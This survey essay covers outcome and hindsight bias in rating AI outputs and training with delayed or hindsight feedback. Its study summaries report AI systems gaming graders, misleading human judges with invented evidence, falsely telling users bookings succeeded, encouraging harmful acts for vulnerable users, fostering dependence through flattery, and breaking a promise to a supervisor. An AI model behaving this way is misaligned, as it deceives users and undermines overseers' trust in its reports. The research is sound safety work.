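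If a system can change what people want, even accurate records don't settle what counts as a good result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them and want more if he were shown one. He would rate the first at −100 and each later one at 100. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system that maximizes the total of his ratings, each taken when he gives it, will start showing him conspiracy theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

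Using Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but only because he starts out sceptical. If he already believed in conspiracies, the system would keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Using his final preferences would reward the system for making him easy to please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so impractically cautious that the best action in many settings is to do nothing. A company that uses the outcome standard must therefore choose whose preferences count, which date to take them from, and when to measure the results.

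Adding up approval over a long relationship can also reward a system for making its user dependent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can give the most helpful answer or a flattering, slightly less useful one that builds reliance. A reliant user rates the same answer higher. In a simplified calculation, suppose one flattering answer lowers approval by 0.1 now and adds 0.02 to every later rating. With a discount factor of γ, flattery increases total discounted approval if 0.02γ/(1 − γ) is more than 0.1, so γ must exceed about 0.83. In both the model and this calculation, flattery increases the total at any positive γ if it doesn't lower approval now, and never does if reliance doesn't raise ratings.

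Checking answers against the facts during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an AI that predicts whether code is correct, with an engineer marking its answers. They prove two results:

1. If the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, an AI that scores as well as possible will repeat those mistakes.
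2. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that reports what the engineer would conclude.

The second result supports Demski's worry about labelled examples of bridge-building. An AI that says whether the code works and one that says what the engineer would think give different answers only when the code has a flaw that the engineer can't find. Replacing the engineer with automatic tests would reduce the number of mistakes, but the AI could learn to predict test results instead.

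The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. It covers training methods that do not favor one AI over another that is equally capable, so a method that also examined the AI's internal workings might avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction but offer no solution.

### What the proofs leave out

Since 2021, researchers have applied these models widely, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the subjects. But someone has to draw the diagram first, and a missing arrow can hide an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also note that a diagram doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It treats an assistant that could gain a thousandth of a point by flattery the same as one that could double its score that way.

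Most of these proofs also describe the best policy for a given objective, and training may produce a different one. Uesato and colleagues found that one of their decoupled methods needed a correction for how often the agent asked about each action. Without the correction, the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19% even though the overseer's ratings followed the same rule, so a diagram of the objective alone would not have shown the problem.

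Removing the incentive to manipulate a judge does not make the judge accurate. Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer knows enough to approve of the actions with the best long-term results.

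## Experiments on human judgment: outcome bias and hindsight bias

An overseer who waits for the consequences before rating an AI output has more information, but psychologists have found that knowing the outcome also distorts judgment. *Hindsight bias* means overestimating, after learning an outcome, how foreseeable it was. *Outcome bias* means rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the outcome doesn't change how good the decision was when it was made. Suppose a company's supplier goes bankrupt. A manager who insists that anyone could have seen it coming may be showing hindsight bias. A manager who accepts that the risk was only 5%, but calls the choice of supplier stupid because of the bankruptcy, is showing outcome bias.

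### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

The founding study of hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. For the others, Fischhoff added a sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes, chosen at random, as the true one. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

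Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students who had read of an outcome thought it more likely than students who hadn't. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

This result alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because news of a British victory might reasonably change someone's view of such wars. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how *other* students, who hadn't heard the result, had answered. Those who knew the result guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. A reviewer deciding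 whether an AI adviser should have foreseen a loss has much the same task.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcomes

In Fischhoff's experiments, the outcome changed people's estimates of probability. Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether outcomes affect ratings even when the odds are fixed, so they stated the odds and told participants that the decision maker had no other relevant information.

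In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched cases, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was a success.

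In another experiment, 40 people rated gambles from −30 to 30. In one set, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. He would learn the result of the gamble whichever he chose.

| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating of his decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | wins $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | wins nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | would have won nothing | 15.1 |

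In both of the last two rows the man receives $200, but people thought better of his choice when the gamble he had refused would have failed. Reviewers who compare an AI output with a baseline could make the same error if learning how the baseline turned out changes their opinion of the output.

In one experiment, people preferred the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a partner who twice chooses a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. Half the cards in the ordinary deck are red, and the proportion in the "mystery" deck is unknown. In one version, the partner chooses the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary deck. A red card on the first draw is a reason to stay with the mystery deck, and a black card is a reason to leave it, so a partner who switches after losing makes a better second choice than one who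 switches after winning. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### Replications

Outcome bias has replicated well in a much larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. The standardized effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. It was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did.

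The replication also makes it less clear that people are making a mistake by their own standards. Of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned after their first experiment, seven said that outcomes shouldn't count. In the replication, only 44 people said so, and the average answer leaned clearly toward counting them. Participants answered after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying the ratings they had just given. Even the 44 who said outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well (d = 0.64).

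Recent attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had more mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that success and two failures, including a preregistered Brazilian study of 431 people by Seda and colleagues (2025).

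These failures have to be weighed against the rest of the literature. Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers that featured hindsight bias, with evidence from many countries and age groups. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect size of about 0.39. Hindsight bias therefore seems real but moderate, and it may be weaker in some groups of raters than in others.

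### Doctors, coaches and jurors

Expertise doesn't remove these effects. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points.

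In Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), some participants considered at an imagined public hearing whether a city should take a precaution against a flood. Three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Others read parallel evidence as part of a trial after a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. Courts have some protections against hindsight bias, but the experiment shows that honest people can reach very different conclusions from similar evidence depending on whether they know the outcome.

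Aiyer and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gives them very little information. Another study they cite found weaker outcome bias among more senior medical staff, so experience may reduce the bias somewhat.

### Why knowing the outcome changes judgment

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event. One detail in the account of the Gurkha war was that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who read of a British victory rated this detail's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among students who didn't know the result. Once people have reinterpreted the details to fit the outcome, they have trouble recovering how things looked without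 it.

Hindsight bias may be partly a side effect of learning. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, built on an earlier experiment in which people remembered their old estimates as more accurate than they were. People did this even when they had learned only about other objects in the same domain, and their estimates for new objects also improved. A reviewer who has learned a lot from an AI system's failures may therefore be especially bad at remembering how little anyone knew beforehand.

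Outcome bias appears even when the probabilities are fixed, so it needs a further explanation. Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn the sensible rule that bad results are often a sign of bad decisions, and apply it where it doesn't hold. A death may also draw attention to the arguments against operating. They tested this second idea by asking participants how important each argument was. The results supported it in some types of case but not others, so it can explain only part of the effect. A few participants treated luck as a skill, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

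### When an outcome is real evidence

A bad result can be a clue to carelessness when the judge doesn't know everything the decision maker knew. The judge can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how strong the clue is.

Suppose that 20% of an assistant's recommendations are careless. Careless recommendations lead to harm 30% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time. If a recommendation leads to harm, the probability that it was careless is

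(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 43%.

The right adjustment depends on what the reviewer has already established.

| What the reviewer knows about the recommendation | Chance it was careless, before the result | After harm | After no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 20% | 43% | 16% |
| The reasoning looks sound | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| A complete record proves it was careful | 0% | 0% | 0% |

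Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to match the last row, where any change in the rating is bias. In the other rows, a reviewer is biased only if they change the rating too much.

If half of all harms are permanent, whether the advice was careless or careful, learning that a particular harm is permanent leaves the figure at 43%. The reviewers in the anaesthesia study could justify their harsher ratings only if poor care makes permanent injury more likely relative to temporary injury. That may be true of some cases, but the tendency would have to be strong to explain a difference of 31 points.

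Hindsight bias can also make an otherwise correct calculation wrong by distorting the probabilities used in it. Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds. A 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9) would then look like a risk of about 18% (odds of 2 to 9). If a company tells its assistant to warn users about any risk above 15%, a reviewer with this bias would wrongly conclude that the assistant broke the rule by not warning about the 10% risk.

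Outcomes can also help improve later decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that we learn something about a deck of unknown composition by drawing a card from it, but nothing about an ordinary deck by drawing a card and putting it back. When an AI company doesn't know how often its assistant's advice fails, each result is like a card from the unknown deck. A thousand results could show that advice the assistant calls "95% safe" is safe only 85% of the time.

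### What reduces the biases

Telling people to disregard the outcome does little to reduce its effect on their judgments. In Fischhoff's experiments, the instruction reduced the effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In their imagined trial, Kamin and Rachlinski tried a procedure meant to reduce hindsight bias, and it made no significant difference either.

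Giving people a specific task works better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) found less hindsight bias among neuropsychologists who had to write down a reason each possible diagnosis might have been correct. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues that reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for a rating.

The most reliable way to avoid these biases is to keep the outcome from the person judging the decision. This is often impractical in medicine or business, where everyone involved already knows what happened. It is much easier with an AI assistant, because the company can save the conversation and the documents the assistant had open, and give them to someone who doesn't know the outcome.

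### Judging AI decisions and human decisions

People may give results more weight when they judge machines than when they judge other people. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues showed people in the United States dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, an AI adviser would get less credit than a human one for a sensible recommendation that failed.

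People also seem to lose more trust in algorithms than in humans after seeing them make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely to rely on it afterwards than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Neither result is a clean test of outcome bias. A clean test would vary both the adviser and the outcome, keep the advice and the odds the same, and check whether a bad outcome lowers the AI's rating more than the human's. The model's errors were also evidence about its accuracy, although people seem to have given them too much weight.

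### AI systems as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to rate the outputs of other models, so it matters whether these judges share the human biases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapted the hindsight experiment for several current models, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In one conversation, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, it learned that the outcome had happened and had to disregard this and predict from the situation alone.

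On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave reconstructed estimates slightly lower than their real predictions, so they did not show the human pattern. Jhang doesn't identify the cause, and because the situations come from a public dataset, the models may have seen them in training. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points. Jhang also cites a 2026 study of patients' medical histories by Matsuura and colleagues, in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments in the direction of hindsight bias. Models may therefore avoid the bias on simple questions but show it when judging long clinical records.

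There is clearer evidence that results affect AI judges' ratings of work. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, collected 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write a test that detects a particular software bug. An AI judge read the record of each attempt and rated the quality of the work. They then checked whether those ratings predicted which tests were good, meaning that they failed because of the bug and passed once it was fixed. Across pairs of one good and one bad test, their largest judge rated the good one higher about 73% of the time. This rose to about 83% when they also told the judge the result of running each test on the buggy code.

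The records were identical, so the change came from the verdict and not from a closer reading of the agent's work. That change was not necessarily an error. The verdict was evidence of quality, since every good test ran and failed on the buggy code. But a company that already records the verdict would count it twice if it added the judge's rating as a separate measure of quality. Ratings the judge gave without seeing the verdict only slightly improved predictions based on the verdict and the cost of the attempt.

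AI judges can also miss bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and so reward the "dumb luck" described earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this failure, which it calls "fallacy oversight", among the known biases of AI judges.

As with people, warning an AI judge about a bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that information about an earlier score shifted the ratings of seven out of eight models. In the one case where the study tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) explores preventing a model from seeing the information at all. A developer can easily do this with an AI judge by starting a new conversation and leaving the result out.

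### Rating AI outputs after the fact

Most of these experiments used *vignettes*, short written cases that supply the relevant facts. Because only the outcome varies, vignettes are good at showing that outcomes influence judgment, but they are much worse at showing how large the problem is in real reviews. A reviewer of AI advice seldom knows the true odds or has a complete record, so some of the influence that would be bias in a vignette may be justified. Reviewers may also take more care when their rating affects someone's job or a product's release, or be harsher when they have to answer to an injured customer.

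Two other gaps matter for AI. No one in Baron and Hershey's experiments or the replication rated the bypass decision without knowing its outcome, so the results don't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Participants also rated other people's decisions, whereas a user who accepted an assistant's advice and lost money is partly judging their own choice. That user might blame the assistant more to protect their pride, or less to avoid admitting they were wrong to trust it.

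Even so, the evidence is strong enough to justify judging the quality of advice separately from its outcome, since a late rating mixes the two. One reviewer can rate the advice using only what the assistant and the user knew at the time, while someone else records what happened. The company can then compare ratings with outcomes over many cases. If highly rated advice keeps turning out badly, the reviewers are missing something, and hindsight feedback may be the only way to find out what it is.

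Hiding the outcome can cause reviewers to miss errors in individual cases, because people often use a bad result to work out where to look. A reviewer who sees only the television shopper's conversation, for example, might think the advice was excellent. After a harmful result, it makes sense to search the record again for errors the first reviewer missed. A false claim about the television counts against the advice no matter how reviewers found it. If they find only that a known 5% risk came true, the original rating should stand.

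## Training experiments: feedback before and after the consequences are known

Outcome bias is a reason to collect ratings before anyone knows the result. But training a model on these ratings may teach it to make its answers convincing rather than correct. Several research groups have tested this, and some have tried training on later feedback instead.

### Answers that only look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the test with human judges. They used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. Both tasks had reliable answers, so Wen and colleagues could count the judges' mistakes.

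For the stories, they tried two reward models, one built from ratings of arguments about such stories and the other from general chatbot preferences. They had too few ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
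|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The story questions had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% was worse than guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs could pass. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

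The story results now look doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average story had about 5,000. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

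Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the shortened stories back, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems. In their post on ICLR Blogposts, they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. They seem to be right about the part that used stories.

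### Harm aimed at a few users

A model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will score its answer, but it may know a lot about a user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can teach a model to exploit this knowledge. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations and ratings and trained it again.

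Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, which they couldn't check at the time. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to agree with extreme political views.

In one version of the therapy chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave sensible advice to everyone else. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from these users and −1 from all the others. Encouraging everybody would average −0.96, but a model that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the users who reward it and earn 1 from each. Being rare therefore doesn't protect vulnerable users, and it makes the harm harder to detect. This model did no worse than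 the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Sycophancy has also appeared in a released assistant.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped inventing bookings and started discouraging people from travelling.

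One of their tasks already included a kind of hindsight. A user who was unsure about, say, trying a cigarette asked for advice, acted on it, and then rated the rest of the conversation. The simulation made the harmful choice pleasant at first, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Asking for a rating afterwards doesn't help if the harm appears only after the rating.

The study used only simulated users, which were designed to reward bad behaviour, so it shows how training on such ratings affects a model but not how often real people give them.

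### Models that follow the grader

A model may earn high ratings through habits that happen to please, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. These look the same until the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart:

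1. Train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. Train another copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so the copies can't simply imitate a described response. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but can then finish a coding job only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

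Without any documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the same 87% rate. Most of the change therefore came from its belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour may depend on what it thinks someone is scoring.

The same method works with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence over such choices grew during training, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat. For one coding habit, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 on Kimi K2.5.

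They suspect that the main cause is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which an automatic process scores the finished work. If so, replacing human approval with automatic checks won't prevent the problem.

### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues keep the human-style rating but ask for it later. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the result to the rater. The theory behind it compares two quantities:

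- *Foresight value* is the utility the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- *Hindsight value* is the expected utility according to a separate model of the world.

In both, the conversation can influence the user's decision, but in foresight value it can also influence how good the result of that decision looks.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and one set has a 10% chance of having it. Buying the set is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant claims that the set has 8K, and the shopper becomes 90% sure and buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the claim looks much better than honest advice that leads to no purchase. The hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

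This works only if the simulated outcome is independent of what the assistant said. If the simulator is given the conversation and treats the claim as true, the simulated television will probably have 8K, and the false claim will be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the assistant can't cause them. If the simulator gave the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the value would be −0.4 and training would still discourage the false claim. Above 50%, training would favour the bad recommendation, so independence doesn't make up for a very inaccurate simulator.

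Independence also doesn't cover everything the rater knows, because the rater has still read the conversation. They may give a charming assistant a higher score even if the television is just as disappointing.

### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping advice, with smaller experiments on restaurants and online courses. Each shopper has one essential requirement and chooses among three products. The chatbot's table, hidden from the shopper, lists eight features of each product as present, absent or unspecified. They measure the shopper's true utility as follows:

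- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid

In one example, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. A third set cost $1,010, but the table didn't specify its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said it also had 8K, and the simulated shopper bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

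The chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and simulated the outcomes. In one set of training runs, immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight feedback lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes instead, the utility was still 0.12.

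The study by Liang and colleagues, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, also included 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. A return counted as regret.

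| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight simulation (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference of 0.05 in the immediate ratings is about a third of its standard error, too small to distinguish the chatbots. A company that relied on such ratings would need roughly 3,200 people per chatbot for a difference that small to reach twice its standard error, and it would then release the worse chatbot. With 100 people per chatbot, the difference in utility was more than five times its standard error.

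The experiment gives good evidence for this kind of task, but the task favours hindsight ratings. Each product either meets the requirement or doesn't, and the shopper finds out at once, so a bad result usually comes from bad information. The experiment doesn't test cases where sound advice ends badly through luck, and outcome bias could make a hindsight rating unfair in those cases. Ten shopping scenarios are also a small sample, even with 20 people in each.

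The simulated raters are another weakness. Liang and colleagues checked them by showing 30 people each of ten scenarios from the training data. The simulated raters preferred the same store as the majority of people in all ten, and their buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time. That is reassuring for shopping, but it isn't much evidence that simulated raters would match people on medical or career advice.

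Hindsight can also leave out the baseline, which is what the other options would have brought. In one failure, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 one did too. The purchase met the requirement, so the shopper had no reason to complain, but it scored only 0.81. Most of the experiments used this "partial" hindsight, but a fuller version, which Liang and colleagues call "oracle" hindsight, includes the baseline.

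Seeing further ahead has a cost as well. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees the first N steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

The limit on the possible error shrinks quickly as the rater sees further ahead if later rewards count for much less. But if each step is a day and γ is 0.99, the rater has to see about 460 days before the possible error falls below one day's range of rewards. A simulator that predicts product features well may be useless over that period. The MONA paper separately objects that hindsight feedback can reward multi-step schemes the rater doesn't understand.

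### Training on events that have already resolved

Training on real events removes the need for a simulator. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to forecast news events such as elections and court decisions. The events had already resolved, so nobody had to wait for the results, but the model saw only articles from before a cutoff date. A separate model looked up what happened without seeing the forecast, which keeps the outcome independent of the output, as in RLHS.

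If the forecast probability is p, the reward is log p when the event happens and log(1 − p) when it doesn't. This rewards forecasts that express uncertainty accurately. For an event with a 70% chance, the average reward is −0.61 for a forecast of 70% and −0.93 for a forecast of 95%.

A sensible forecast could still score badly if the result is surprising. Turtel and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling four forecasts for every event and rewarding each one relative to the group's average. Because all four are scored against the same result, much of the luck cancels out.

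After training on 5,120 questions, the model took a test of 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The original score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to everything. The gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right fell by about half. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

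This is probably the cleanest example of training on outcomes, partly because a forecaster has an easier job than an adviser. The events in the training data would have happened whatever the model predicted, so the model couldn't improve its score by influencing them, and no one needed a baseline to score its predictions. An adviser's output, by contrast, affects what the user does, and the records show only the result of the option the user chose.

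### Assigning credit over long delays

When an agent makes many decisions before anyone measures the result, the training method has to identify which decisions caused that result. This is the *credit assignment* problem. Rewarding every action in a successful run also rewards any mistakes the agent made.

Suppose an agent makes one decision a day for 90 days, and each day adds random variation to the final profit with a standard deviation of 1. If one good decision raises the final profit by 1, it would take about 720 runs with that decision and 720 without it for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. Scoring only five days would reduce this to 40 runs of each, but would miss any later effects.

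The *optimisation horizon* controls this trade-off. It is the number of future steps whose rewards count when the method adjusts an action. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a loss 30 days later has only about 4% of its full weight. Lengthening the horizon isn't always practical. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became so unstable that the harmful behaviour increased little beyond the level reached with one or two steps.

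Consequences are easier to trace to an action when they follow it immediately. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trained agents on how software tools responded to each action. One copy of the model sees the response and teaches another copy, which has to choose the action without seeing it. The model also learns to predict the response. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had a success rate on customer-service tasks 4.1 percentage points higher than one trained with a standard method that rewards completed tasks.

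Delays are much harder for agents to handle. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put models in charge of buying for a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. In most of the tasks, customers who receive too little reduce their orders over the following weeks. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In a closer study of nine models, the agents connected falling orders to their own earlier shortages in 21.4% of the runs where this could happen. They made that connection and also protected every customer within three days in just 3.7%.

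Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by replaying saved runs. They restored the business as it stood on a morning between days 60 and 85 and let the model finish the quarter four times. Each attempt had the same past and faced the same random events, so any difference in profit came from the model's later choices. An attempt scored 1 if it made more profit than the saved run and 0 if it didn't.

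They had also tried rewarding profit in dollars. A crashed run counted as a $65,000 loss, which made the other attempts from that morning look excellent, even when they finished more than $3,000 behind the saved run. The all-or-nothing reward avoids this, but like the reward for naming the best drug in Jill's case, it ignores the size of a loss, so an attempt that falls $1 short scores the same as one that ruins the business.

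On a business not used in training, the trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. Its written reasoning identified the effects of shortages about as often as before, so training mainly changed how the model responded to them. The average loss shrank by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The replays began no earlier than day 60, so the training never covered a delay longer than 30 days.

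## Training experiments: approval that is kept independent of outcomes

Training on results reinforces whatever led to a good score, including a series of actions that nobody would have approved if they had understood it. One remedy is to rate each action on its merits, without using the results. Researchers first tried something similar in mathematics, where people can check a solution one step at a time.

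### Process and outcome supervision in mathematics

*Outcome supervision* rewards a model for a correct final answer, while *process supervision* rates each step of its working. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on school word problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers as rating steps did, with less labelling, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps too. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that, on harder problems, a reward model trained on step ratings picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers.

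Rating steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to automate it. One way is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then rate the step by how often the final answer is correct. This makes the ratings depend on outcomes again. Many developers now don't rate steps at all and check only the final answer.

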